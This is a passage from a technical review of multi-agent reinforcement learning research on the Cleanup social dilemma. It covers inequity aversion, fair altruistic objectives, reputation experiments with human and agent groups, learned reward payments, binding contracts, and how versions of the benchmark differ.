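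Two changes fixed this. The first grouped agents by how much they had recently cleaned, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. The second gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. Agents trained the second way did as well as the hand-designed guilty agents, even with random partners. So evolution can produce the preference without a designer setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but in the second case the designer put the group's interest into the selection rule instead.

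Inequity aversion also treats equal rewards as the goal, which causes problems when the agents differ. Demir and colleagues changed Harvest so that five of ten agents got half a point per apple and the other five got one and a half. The low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did, and were penalized so heavily for it that they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. To fix this, Demir and colleagues proposed measuring each agent's trace against its own highest and lowest values so far, and holding agents with more influence on the game to a stricter standard. With these changes, both types cooperated in Harvest. They didn't test Cleanup, where the same problem would arise if one agent cleaned faster than the rest.

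### Altruism with a fair group objective

An altruistic agent gains when others gain, whether it is ahead of them or behind. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, altruists produced the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate no apples. A little self-interest can help. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) gave six agents 80% of their reward from the group's average and 20% from their own apples. These agents earned 33% more than agents that shared everything, because four of them picked apples, compared with two when everything was shared.

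Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, keep the altruism but change what the agents add up. If $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected discounted reward, agent $i$ maximises

$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

This $\alpha$ is the degree of altruism, unrelated to the envy weight above. The logarithm makes an extra apple count for more when it goes to a poor agent. An apple for an agent that expects 5 counts about four times as much as an apple for one that expects 20, so a plan that leaves the cleaners with almost no apples scores badly.

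The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the effect. Adding one point to each of the payoffs used earlier avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Each player then gets 4 for mutual cooperation, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the exploited cooperator gets 1. Cooperation is stable if $\alpha$ is at least $\log(5/4) / \log(4/1)$, or 0.16. With a plain sum of payoffs, the threshold would be (5 − 4) / (4 − 1), or 0.33. Agents with the fair objective need less altruism because the logarithm gives the victim's loss more weight relative to the defector's gain.

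In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in short episodes of 100 steps. With the fair objective and $\alpha = 1$, where all agents have the same objective, the group collected about 120 apples per episode. Agents that maximised the plain total collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to pick apples, which gave a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Among the groups with the fair objective, $\alpha = 0.7$ did best and full altruism ($\alpha = 1$) did worst, in line with what Radke and colleagues had found.

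The threefold advantage is probably overstated. Training lasted 300,000 steps, compared with the 160 million that Radke and colleagues used, so the agents trained on the plain total may not have had time to learn. Xu and colleagues also note that apples grew too fast for seven agents to make them scarce. They didn't test inequity-averse agents, so the experiment can't show whether the new objective works better than inequity aversion.

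### Fairness about future rewards

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do make that comparison. (The paper went online in July 2026, under a 2022 conference header.) Their agents look at each player's return $R_j$, the discounted reward it collects from the present step onwards. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

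$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower value means more altruism. The second setting, $\rho$, controls fairness. Inequality carries no penalty at $\rho = 1$, but lower values penalise it. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. If both agents expect 10 points, each has a utility of 10. If one expects 18 and the other 2, the richer agent's utility is 4.3. With altruism alone ($\rho = 1$), it would be 6.8.

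They trained pairs of agents and made the cleaning beam fail half the time, which makes it harder for one agent to keep the river clean alone. Over ten runs for each method, the results were:

| Agents | Collective return per episode | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair | 310 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Rewarded with the group's average | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
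| Self-interested | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |

An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. When the beam worked every time, both agents in a pair cleaned in only six of the ten runs if they were altruistic and fair, and in three if they were inequity-averse. Raising altruism alone increased cleaning, while raising concern for fairness alone spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total.

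This directly addresses the complaint that inequity-averse agents look only at the past. It also seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose forward-looking agents did worse than their backward-looking ones. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues relied on the agents' own predictions, which are poor early in training. Wei and colleagues use the rewards that actually followed, which the training program can look up once the episode is over.

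The other limits remain in both newer studies. All the agents have the same preference, and the researchers chose its strength by trying different values, so it is as much built in as guilt was. Neither study puts a selfish agent among the altruists. There is reason to expect that it would do well, because an altruist gains from a free-rider's apples as well as from anyone else's. Xu and colleagues' logarithm would reduce that gain as the free-rider got richer, but would never turn it into a loss. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, so a selfish partner would face little punishment.

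## Human groups and reputation-seeking agents in the same game

Researchers have given Cleanup agents many different social preferences, but at first nobody checked whether any of these agents behaved like people playing the same game. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment that they first described in 2021 and report in their 2025 paper. They needed a motive that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken within an hour, which rules out guilt about unequal rewards. The wish for a good reputation is easier to manipulate, because a reputation depends on other players knowing who did what. If people clean partly to look good, they should clean less when nobody can tell who is cleaning.

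### The experiment with people

The players were the same 120 people whose records produced the human Schelling diagram described earlier. They came from the participant pool of University College London's psychology department and played in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition. Players got £15 for taking part plus half a penny per point, and took home £30.85 on average. (One passage in the paper awards a point for every two apples, but the tutorial promised a penny for two apples, so each apple must have earned one point.)

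The game was DeepMind's Cleanup, with settings adapted to human reaction times. Apples grew at full speed until waste covered 30% of the river, and stopped growing at 60%. Players could fine each other, losing 4 points themselves and taking 40 from the target. The tutorial called the waste "dirt" so that players wouldn't think the game was about the environment.

In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five coloured bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and the screen showed only the player's own bar. The anonymous condition therefore removed both the other players' identities and the running record of their work.

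In a questionnaire afterwards, 94% of players said they had paid attention to the five bars, while 33% said they had paid attention to the single bar. Players also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

### A penalty for cleaning less than the others

The agents received an image of their surroundings and five additional numbers, one for each member of the group, that tracked recent cleaning. For agent $j$, the number is a fading count:

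$$c_j^t = 0.97\,c_j^{t-1} + q_j^t$$

Here $q_j^t$ is 1 if the agent cleaned on step $t$ and 0 if it didn't. A step of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps. On top of its points from the game, each agent received the intrinsic reward

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the group's average count. The structure is borrowed from inequity aversion, but the agent compares cleaning instead of apples. Each agent had its own weights, drawn at random between 2.4 and 3.0 for $\alpha$ and between 0.16 and 0.20 for $\beta$.

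If four agents each clean on one step in ten and the fifth never cleans, the cleaners' counts settle at around 0.1 / (1 − 0.97) = 3.3, which makes the group average 2.7. With $\alpha = 2.7$, the free-rider loses about 7 points per step, far more than it could earn by picking apples. Each cleaner's count is 0.7 above the average, and each cleaner loses only about 0.12 points per step.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to appear generous because generosity attracts partners and allies. The formula fits that theory only loosely. An agent incurs a small penalty for cleaning more than the others, so it does best by cleaning exactly the average amount. That looks more like a strong dislike of doing less than one's share, combined with a weak dislike of doing more. The penalty is also zero if nobody cleans, so the pressure starts only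 once some agent has cleaned.

The random weights were meant to reflect differences between people, but the paper doesn't justify their ranges or describe any attempt to fit them to the human data. The agents also played shorter episodes under harsher settings, in which no apples grew when waste was above 32%. Readers can therefore fairly compare the direction of anonymity's effect on people and agents, but not its size.

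For each condition, the researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents in randomly mixed groups, then stopped the learning and tested 24 groups of five over seven episodes. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the numbers about other agents' cleaning. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first reported the same experiments in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, where they wrote instead that the numbers left out cleaning by agents more than nine squares away. In both descriptions, the agent's penalty depends on the noisy or incomplete numbers.

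### What anonymity changed

These are the averages per group and episode:

| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: collective return | 1,227 | 982 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Agents: collective return | 604 | 339 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The order of the conditions had no significant effect on the human groups, and their returns didn't change significantly between the first and last episodes of a condition, so practice and tiredness are unlikely explanations.

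Anonymity reduced human groups' cleaning by 15% and their earnings by 20%, but they still earned far more than the roughly 550 apples that a group collected when none of its members counted as a cooperator. The agents' cleaning fell by 29% and their return by 44%, which is closer to a collapse. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation in both people and agents, which is much too strong for people.

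Earlier research also suggests a moderate effect. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results on whether people behave more generously when others can observe them. The average correlation was 0.14, so being observed explained about 2% of the variation in generosity. The effect was stronger in laboratory studies, in repeated games and in social dilemmas, and the Cleanup experiment was all three. However, *Green when seen?*, a laboratory study of environmental conservation, found no support for the effect.

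### Taking turns at the river

A group can share the cleaning by dividing the river into territories or by taking turns. To measure turn-taking, the researchers listed the order in which players entered the river to clean. An entry scores 0 if the same player made the previous one, 0.25 if one other entry came between that player's two, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The group's score is the average across entries, so a group of five in perfect rotation gets 1 and a group with a single cleaner gets 0.

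Identifiable groups scored higher than anonymous ones, at 0.62 against 0.58 for people and 0.75 against 0.56 for agents. Their territoriality, which measures how little the players' areas of the river overlap, was lower, at 0.36 against 0.42 for people and 0.42 against 0.58 for agents. Part of this difference may arise simply because players who spend more time in the river are more likely to cross the same squares.

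The turn-taking scores need a baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. If five players enter the river purely at random, each equally likely to be next, the expected recency penalty is

$$0.2 \times (1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.25 \times 0.8^3) = 0.41$$

and the score is 0.59. The agents' 0.75 is well above this and suggests real rotation. The human score of 0.62 is barely above it. There may still have been some rotation in the human groups, since random entry produces a lower score when some players rarely clean. With only three active cleaners, for example, it would be 0.40. But the small rise from 0.58 to 0.62 could also mean that more people joined in, without any better order.

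Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical breakdown of the effect of identifiability on the return, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 points in the human groups and 124 of the 265 in the agent groups. The link between turn-taking and return is only a correlation, because the experiments didn't control how much groups took turns. Keenness to clean, for example, might lead a group both to take turns more and to earn more.

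Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is common because it is easy to discover. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce unless someone else takes over, and players in the orchard can learn to treat the departure as a signal to do so. Territories are harder to discover, because five agents moving at random will almost never each stay in their own part of the river. This argument is plausible, but it also applies to agents with no interest in reputation, so if it is right, turn-taking is weak evidence for the reputation motive.

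### Could other motives produce the same behaviour?

The agents' design partly explains why anonymity affects them as it affects people. Their reputation penalty depends on the numbers about other agents' cleaning, and the anonymous condition corrupts those numbers, so a drop in cooperation was likely. The experiment also shows that a penalty of this kind is enough to get the river cleaned, and that weakening it changes the agents' behaviour in the same direction as hiding identities changes people's.

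Several other explanations would fit the human results. For example, players may want only apples and use the five bars to decide whether to go to the river. The bars show how much cleaning is going on and who has just done some, which could help players avoid both a dirty river and a wasted trip.

Fear of fines is another possible explanation. A free-rider with its own colour and a short bar is easier to single out for a fine than an anonymous one. The researchers kept the fines for consistency with earlier work and didn't vary them, so the experiment can't separate concern for reputation from concern about losing 40 points.

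A later experiment with agents in Harvest suggests this is worth taking seriously. Wu and Silva (*Gossip Agents*, 2026) rewarded agents for being well thought of by the others, and varied how far the agents' opinions of each other spread. When opinions reached the whole group, agents aimed their time-out beams most consistently at those with a bad reputation. Equality was also lower than without reputations, possibly because agents with a bad reputation were hit repeatedly.

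People may also clean because others do, or withhold effort from those who don't. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier Cleanup models can't explain the anonymity effect, because their agents respond to rewards or to the amount of cleaning, regardless of who does it. This is a good argument against inequity aversion, since neither condition displayed the other players' earnings. The argument is weaker against agents that copy how much others contribute, because the anonymous display hid contributions as well as identities.

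Agents can learn to keep track of reputations without any reward for having a good one. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents a random share of each other's rewards in every training episode and told them only roughly how large the shares were. He then tested them with purely selfish rewards. In one test, three agents with visible identities took turns playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, two at a time, while the third watched. An agent that had only watched until the last round defected more often against a partner that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Hiding identities should make this kind of reciprocity much harder.

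The same training method produced cooperation in Cleanup, although Baker didn't test anonymous players there. The Cleanup agents may have learned to be generous rather than to reciprocate, since uncertainty about the shares made no difference in Cleanup but was essential for reciprocity in the three-player test. The method is a serious alternative to the reputation model, but nobody has yet tested it in the same experiment.

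Bradley and colleagues point out that no experiment can distinguish between competitive altruism, reciprocity and the theory that generosity advertises a person's qualities just by comparing observed with unobserved players. All three predict that people will give more when others are watching.

### The controls and what they leave open

The same people played under both conditions, which rules out the possibility that more generous players happened to end up in the identifiable groups. The questionnaire also shows that being identifiable made people more concerned about how they looked, but it can't show that this concern is why they cleaned more.

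A stricter test would separate the two changes, for example by showing the bars without revealing whose they were. The agent experiments also lack a comparison with a population trained in the same setup without the reputation penalty. The anonymous agents are only a partial substitute, because they still had a penalty based on poor information. Training agents with rival motives under both conditions would be even more informative.

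Wu and Silva included agents with no reputation reward in their Harvest experiment. These ended up with about 50 apples each per episode, compared with more than 110 for agents with the reward. This is good evidence that a reputation motive can improve cooperation, though their reward is very generous, since an agent in perfect standing earns a full point per step, as much as if it ate an apple on every step. The agents in the Cleanup study could never gain reward from reputation alone, because their intrinsic reward was always zero or negative.

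Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also report that the penalty was small compared with the apple reward by the end of training, and conclude that it mainly nudges agents towards discovering cleaning. But agents rarely incur a penalty that deters them effectively, so the penalty could still be what keeps trained agents at the river. Removing it and continuing training would show whether they go back to free-riding.

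The 2025 paper says that other models might fit the same facts, and that reputation may not be what drives people to cooperate in the game. The version by McKee and colleagues makes a stronger claim, using the same data to argue that the reputation motive brings about turn-taking. The 2025 paper also acknowledges as a limitation that all the agents in its model already share the norm that cleaning is what counts. The model therefore doesn't explain how a group comes to agree on what deserves a good reputation.

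## Agents that pay each other to clean

Guilt and concern for reputation change what an agent wants, but agents can also reward each other for cleaning. A harvester in Cleanup has a reason to do this because it gets more apples when another agent cleans. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn to give such rewards, using a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent still pursues only its own reward, but it can add to the rewards of the others.

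### Why an option to give reward isn't enough

The obvious way to let agents reward each other is to add a "give reward" action that sends a point or two to another agent. The agents would then learn when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The benefit of paying a partner to clean comes too late for the payer to learn from it. Suppose a harvester pays its partner 2 points for cleaning. The partner's policy stays the same until the learning algorithm next updates it, and the partner may need many updates, spread over many episodes, before it cleans noticeably more often. The harvester's algorithm credits each action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode. In that episode the harvester lost 2 points and gained nothing from the payment, so it learns to stop paying.

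Yang and colleagues tested this in a small game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners ended up with a negative total. Learners with a give-reward action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely over 20 runs.

Another baseline supports the explanation about timing. In a version where only one agent could pay, the researchers kept the payer's behaviour fixed over many of its partner's episodes, then let it learn from how well it did at the end. With this longer horizon, a payer using ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pay, though much more slowly than with LIO.

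### Learning through the partner's update

A LIO agent has two separate neural networks. One is its policy, with weights $\theta_i$. The other is a payment function, with weights $\eta_i$, which looks at the agent's surroundings and at what the others have just done, and outputs a payment $p_{ij}$ to each other agent $j$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. On each step, agent $j$ receives its game reward plus all payments from the others, $r_j + \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}$.
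2. Each agent updates its policy on this total in the ordinary way, which changes its weights from $\theta_j$ to $\hat\theta_j$.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment function to raise its own game reward in the new episode.

To carry out the last step, the algorithm differentiates through the recipients' policy updates. If $J_i$ is the game reward that agent $i$ expects in the new episode, the direction of the adjustment is

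$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \underbrace{\left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{response}} \; \underbrace{\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i}_{\text{benefit}}$$

The response measures how a small change in $i$'s payments would have changed what $j$ learned. The algorithm can calculate it because the policy update is a known formula that contains the payments:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j = \delta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\,\left(\nabla_{\eta_i} G_t^j\right)^{\!\top}$$

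Here $\delta$ is the recipient's learning rate, $o_t^j$ is what it observes, and $G_t^j$ is its discounted total reward, including payments, from step $t$ onwards. The benefit measures how much the change in $j$'s policy helps $i$. It is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines $j$'s actions with $i$'s rewards.

If the harvester pays slightly more when its partner clears waste, the partner becomes more likely to clear it (response) and the harvester finds more apples in the next episode (benefit), so the payment rises. If the harvester instead pays its partner for standing in the orchard, the partner responds just as readily, but the harvester gains nothing and has no reason to keep paying.

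In Escape Room, a variant that reused the first episode to measure the benefit, instead of playing a second one, did worse and paid more than necessary. A single central payer can also use this gradient, and Yang later tried this with other co-authors in both Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build.

Without a cost, an agent could pay out any amount for no purpose. LIO therefore subtracts a penalty, so that each agent's payment function maximises

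$$J_i - \kappa \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} |p_{ij}^t|$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the cost counts. The penalty affects only the payment function. The agent's policy, which decides where it walks and what it picks, never registers that the agent has paid anything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the whole process can be solved by hand. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, defecting gains a player 1 point and loses its partner 2. If agent 1 pays $p_C$ for cooperation and $p_D$ for defection, each update changes agent 2's probability of cooperating in proportion to $p_C - p_D - 1$. Agent 2 therefore becomes more likely to cooperate once $p_C$ exceeds $p_D$ by more than the 1 point it would gain by defecting. Since agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 points to agent 1, agent 1's updates keep raising $p_C$ and lowering $p_D$ until this happens. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that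 two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The proof ignores what agents lose by paying, and they set $\kappa$ to zero in the accompanying experiment.

### One cleans, the other harvests

For Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used two agents on a map of 7 by 7 squares and a harder one of 10 by 10, with episodes of only 50 steps. Apples grow with a probability of up to 0.5 per step on the small map and 0.3 on the large one, and growth stops at 60% and 40% waste respectively. Both agents see the whole map and always face upwards, so an agent has to walk to the river to clean it. There are no fines, and on each step an agent can pay its partner up to 2 points, the value of two apples. Because of these changes, the scores can't be compared with those from the five-agent game.

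In five runs on each map, the LIO pairs collected considerably more apples than self-interested pairs or pairs with the guilt term of Hughes and colleagues. They collected nearly as many as a pair that a central algorithm had trained to maximise their combined reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

The self-interested pairs learned to clean here, but both agents then went after the same apples, so on these maps LIO's advantage was mainly a better division of work. The 7 by 7 map also makes that division fairly easy to find. Schmid, Kölle and Matheis (2023), who reran LIO on this map in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, report that one agent starts by the river and the other close to the apples. Their LIO agents also divided the work, while their self-interested agents earned very little.

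Yang and colleagues tested what the harvester was paying for by pairing it, at intervals during training, with three scripted partners. One cleared waste, one fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one moved around the river without firing. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid significantly more for clearing waste than for missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was also paying for misses.

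Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester had "forgotten" the difference, because by then its real partner almost always hit the waste. This is plausible, since the payment function learns only from what its partner does. A payment rule that works in training may therefore be easy to cheat. A new partner could fire at nothing and collect the reward, at least until the harvester relearned the difference. In Escape Room, where the agents kept taking more random actions, the payments remained accurate.

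### What the payments cost

In Cleanup, $\kappa$ was 0.0001. If an agent paid its partner the maximum of 2 points on all 50 steps, the partner would receive 100 points, and the cost to the agent's payment function would be 0.01 points. So practically all the reward that LIO agents give each other in Cleanup is newly created rather than transferred from their own.

Such a low weight makes sense because the objective includes the full cost of a payment but only the benefit that appears after one policy update. One update changes very little because the learning rate of LIO's policies in Cleanup was also 0.0001. Yang and colleagues found that weighting the cost too heavily drives payments to zero before the agents can learn what payments do.

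The comparison counts only apples, so the created reward doesn't inflate the results, but it does limit what they show. The cleaner picks almost no apples, so its compensation is points that the harvester gives up next to nothing to provide. If the harvester had to hand over its own reward, it would have to give the cleaner about as much as the cleaner could earn by picking apples. The experiment doesn't test whether the harvester would learn to do so.

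The low cost of LIO's payments also makes the comparison with give-reward actions less fair. Agents with those actions bore the full cost of every payment, so in Cleanup LIO had nearly free payments as well as a better way of learning. Escape Room is better evidence for the learning method, because LIO was still far more reliable there when the cost had a weight of 1. However, the payment function learned from that cost at a tenth of the usual rate.

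Whether the payer gives up its own reward matters in theory too. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma still don't cooperate when each can commit unilaterally to side payments. This doesn't contradict the proof for LIO, because Jackson and Wilkie's players pay out of their own rewards. Some later methods use real transfers. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents give away part of their own reward, and Schmid and colleagues let agents trade shares in each other's future rewards.

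LIO also assumes that recipients can't refuse a payment. A payment changes what the recipient learns, which can leave it worse off. In the version of Escape Room with one payer, the recipient learned to pull the lever and kept pulling it after the payments no longer made up for the penalty. Its average reward was negative even with the payments included, whereas standing still would have given it zero. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their combined game reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard against agents using payments to exploit others.

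The basic version of LIO needs access to the other agents' weights and learning updates, which agents with different owners are unlikely to share. In a decentralised version, each agent estimates its partner's policy from the partner's actions and simulates the partner's learning updates. The agent still has to know what its partner observes, what rewards it receives, and that it is a reinforcement learner. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly.

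With more than two agents, paying for cleaning itself becomes a public good. If one harvester pays the cleaner, all the other harvesters get more apples without paying. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) found this second-order dilemma in Cleanup, where some agents benefited from others' payments and typically paid nothing themselves. The proposed remedy is homophily, an added training objective that encourages agents that behave alike in the game to pay alike. Payments remained stable only with this objective, and all of them then went from agents picking apples to agents in the river.

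### Binding contracts

Payments in LIO don't bind either side. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents sign binding contracts instead. Before play starts, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, the game enforces the transfers, and every point one agent gains from them comes from the others.

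Christoffersen and colleagues point out that voluntary gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria. The payer does better to keep its reward once the river is clean, and the recipient does better to go back to the orchard once it has been paid. An enforced contract removes both incentives. They prove that if agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward.

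The equilibrium is efficient because a self-interested proposer gets the most by making the total as large as possible and leaving the others just enough to accept. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two players without a contract get 1 each, and mutual cooperation yields 6 in total. The proposer can therefore offer a contract that leaves its partner with 1 and itself with 5, so the theorem does not guarantee a fair division.

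Under the contract in Cleanup, an agent receives between 0 and 0.2 points for each piece of waste it clears, and the other agents split the payment. At the top rate, an agent that clears a piece every other step earns 0.1 points per step, as much as it would get from picking an apple every ten steps.

Christoffersen and colleagues ran groups of two, four and eight agents, five times each. When agents had to learn which contract to choose at the same time as how to behave under it, performance suffered in the groups of four and eight. They therefore developed a training method in which agents first practise under many different contracts and then choose one. Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani call it Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning in the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). With this method, the groups did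 at least as well as agents trained jointly to maximise the group's total reward.

This result is stronger than LIO's in several ways. The groups are larger, payers give up the reward they hand over, and agents can refuse a bad deal. The contract pays for waste cleared, so agents earn nothing for firing the cleaning beam where there is no waste. But the researchers had already chosen cleaning as the behavior to pay for, so the agents only had to agree on a price. LIO agents had to discover what to reward, although their payment function received a signal showing who had used the cleaning beam.

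The contract is also crude, as it pays the same for each piece of waste cleaned up whether or not the group can use more apples. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that self-interested agents lose some welfare when contracts can't distinguish between situations that call for different behaviour. The proof assumes that in some of these situations the best behaviour isn't an equilibrium under any available contract, and the loss follows almost by definition. The size of the loss in practice depends on the game, and Christoffersen and colleagues' results suggest that it is small in Cleanup. Researchers have since studied contracts that agents write themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which uses a different game, language models negotiate the terms in conversation before they play.

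### How much reward agents have to exchange

A simpler kind of contract makes every agent share a fixed part of whatever it earns. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use this to measure how severe a dilemma is. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

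$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate, so they must exchange at least $1 - s^*$. When agents keep a share of $1/n$, each receives the group's average and the conflict of interest disappears, so $s^*$ lies between $1/n$ and 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators get 3 each however much they exchange. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 but keeps only $4s$, so cooperating is better if $s$ is below 3/4. Against a defector, a cooperator gets $4(1-s)$ and a defector gets 1, which gives the same limit. The self-interest level is therefore 0.75, meaning the players have to exchange a quarter of their rewards to remove the incentive to defect.

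Nobody can calculate the level for Cleanup in this way, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training. They began with one agent, added others until there were seven, and let them all learn selfishly. Then they lowered $s$ in stages, training for 18 million steps at each stage, and looked for the largest $s$ at which the group's return was not significantly below the best they measured. Starting from selfish habits makes the test demanding, because the exchange has to be strong enough to break them. These are the averages over five runs near the threshold:

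| Share kept | Value of own apple relative to another agent's | Collective return | p-value for being below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 3,646 | below 0.01 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4,613 | (best) |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | 4,313 | 0.17 |

Willis and colleagues conclude that $s^*$ is at least 0.25 and below 0.29, so agents have to exchange between 71% and 75% of their rewards. With seven agents, sharing rewards equally would mean giving away 86%. At 0.25, an agent still values its own apple twice as much as any other agent's.

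The estimate depends on the significance threshold, which they set at 0.1. At the more common 0.05, a share of 0.29 would also pass, and the range would become 0.29 to 0.33, the same as they found for a version of Harvest. The data therefore don't show that Cleanup is the harder of the two dilemmas.

The level also depends on the agents' history. When Willis and colleagues started again with agents that had only played alone, groups that kept slightly more than $s^*$ also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, while groups that exchanged nothing did not. Groups at $s^*$ did best, ahead of those that shared completely, which agrees with Radke and colleagues' finding that a little self-interest helps.

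In recordings from one of the runs, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode before the exchange, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If the other six picked equal numbers at a share of 0.25 and the average return of 4,613, the cleaner would receive about 577 points and each of the others about 673. The cleaner would still be far better off than the unpaid cleaners in groups of altruists.

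Agents can exchange rewards without knowing that cleaning is useful or seeing who does it, because they share only what they earn. But they have to commit to the exchange in advance, and the self-interest level is calculated on the assumption that all of them do. An agent that stayed out while the other six exchanged rewards could keep all its own apples and still benefit from the cleaner river.

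## Cleanup as a shared benchmark: versions, speed and unfamiliar partners

Cleanup (often spelled Clean Up) has become a standard test of cooperation, but the name covers several games with different rules. In the best groups that Willis and colleagues trained, seven agents each kept a quarter of their reward, and the average collective return was 4,613. *SocialJax* reports a return of 1,780 for seven agents under the same reward rule in a newer implementation of the game. These figures can't show which agents cooperated better, because both the game and the training differed.

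### One name, several games

DeepMind did not release the version of Cleanup that Hughes and colleagues used in 2018. Eugene Vinitsky, Natasha Jaques and others wrote an open-source version, dated 2019, that was meant to reproduce it. Members of the DeepMind team helped. In their project description, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, the developers suggest reading the program's tests to learn the less obvious rules. The description now begins with a warning that the copy is out of date, along with a strong recommendation to use Melting Pot, DeepMind's later public collection of games.

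The 2019 copy also has a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Agents choose their actions simultaneously, but the program fires their beams one after another, always in the same order. A cleaning beam travels up to five squares and stops at the first waste it hits. Suppose two squares of waste lie one behind the other. Agents A and B can both hit the near one, but only B can reach the far one. If A fires first, it clears the near square and B's beam reaches the far one. If B fires first, it clears the near square and the far one stays dirty. The same positions and actions therefore clear either two squares or one, depending only on how the program numbers the agents. Two agents with identical policies may not clean equally well, though the effect on published results is unknown and may be small.

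The first release of Melting Pot, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Other researchers have continued to modify Cleanup to suit their experiments. Yang and colleagues shrank the map for their work on payments, and Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, uses a version in which firing the cleaning beam loses the agent a point.

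| Version | Agents | Map | What an agent sees | Can it turn? | Penalty beam | Cost of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
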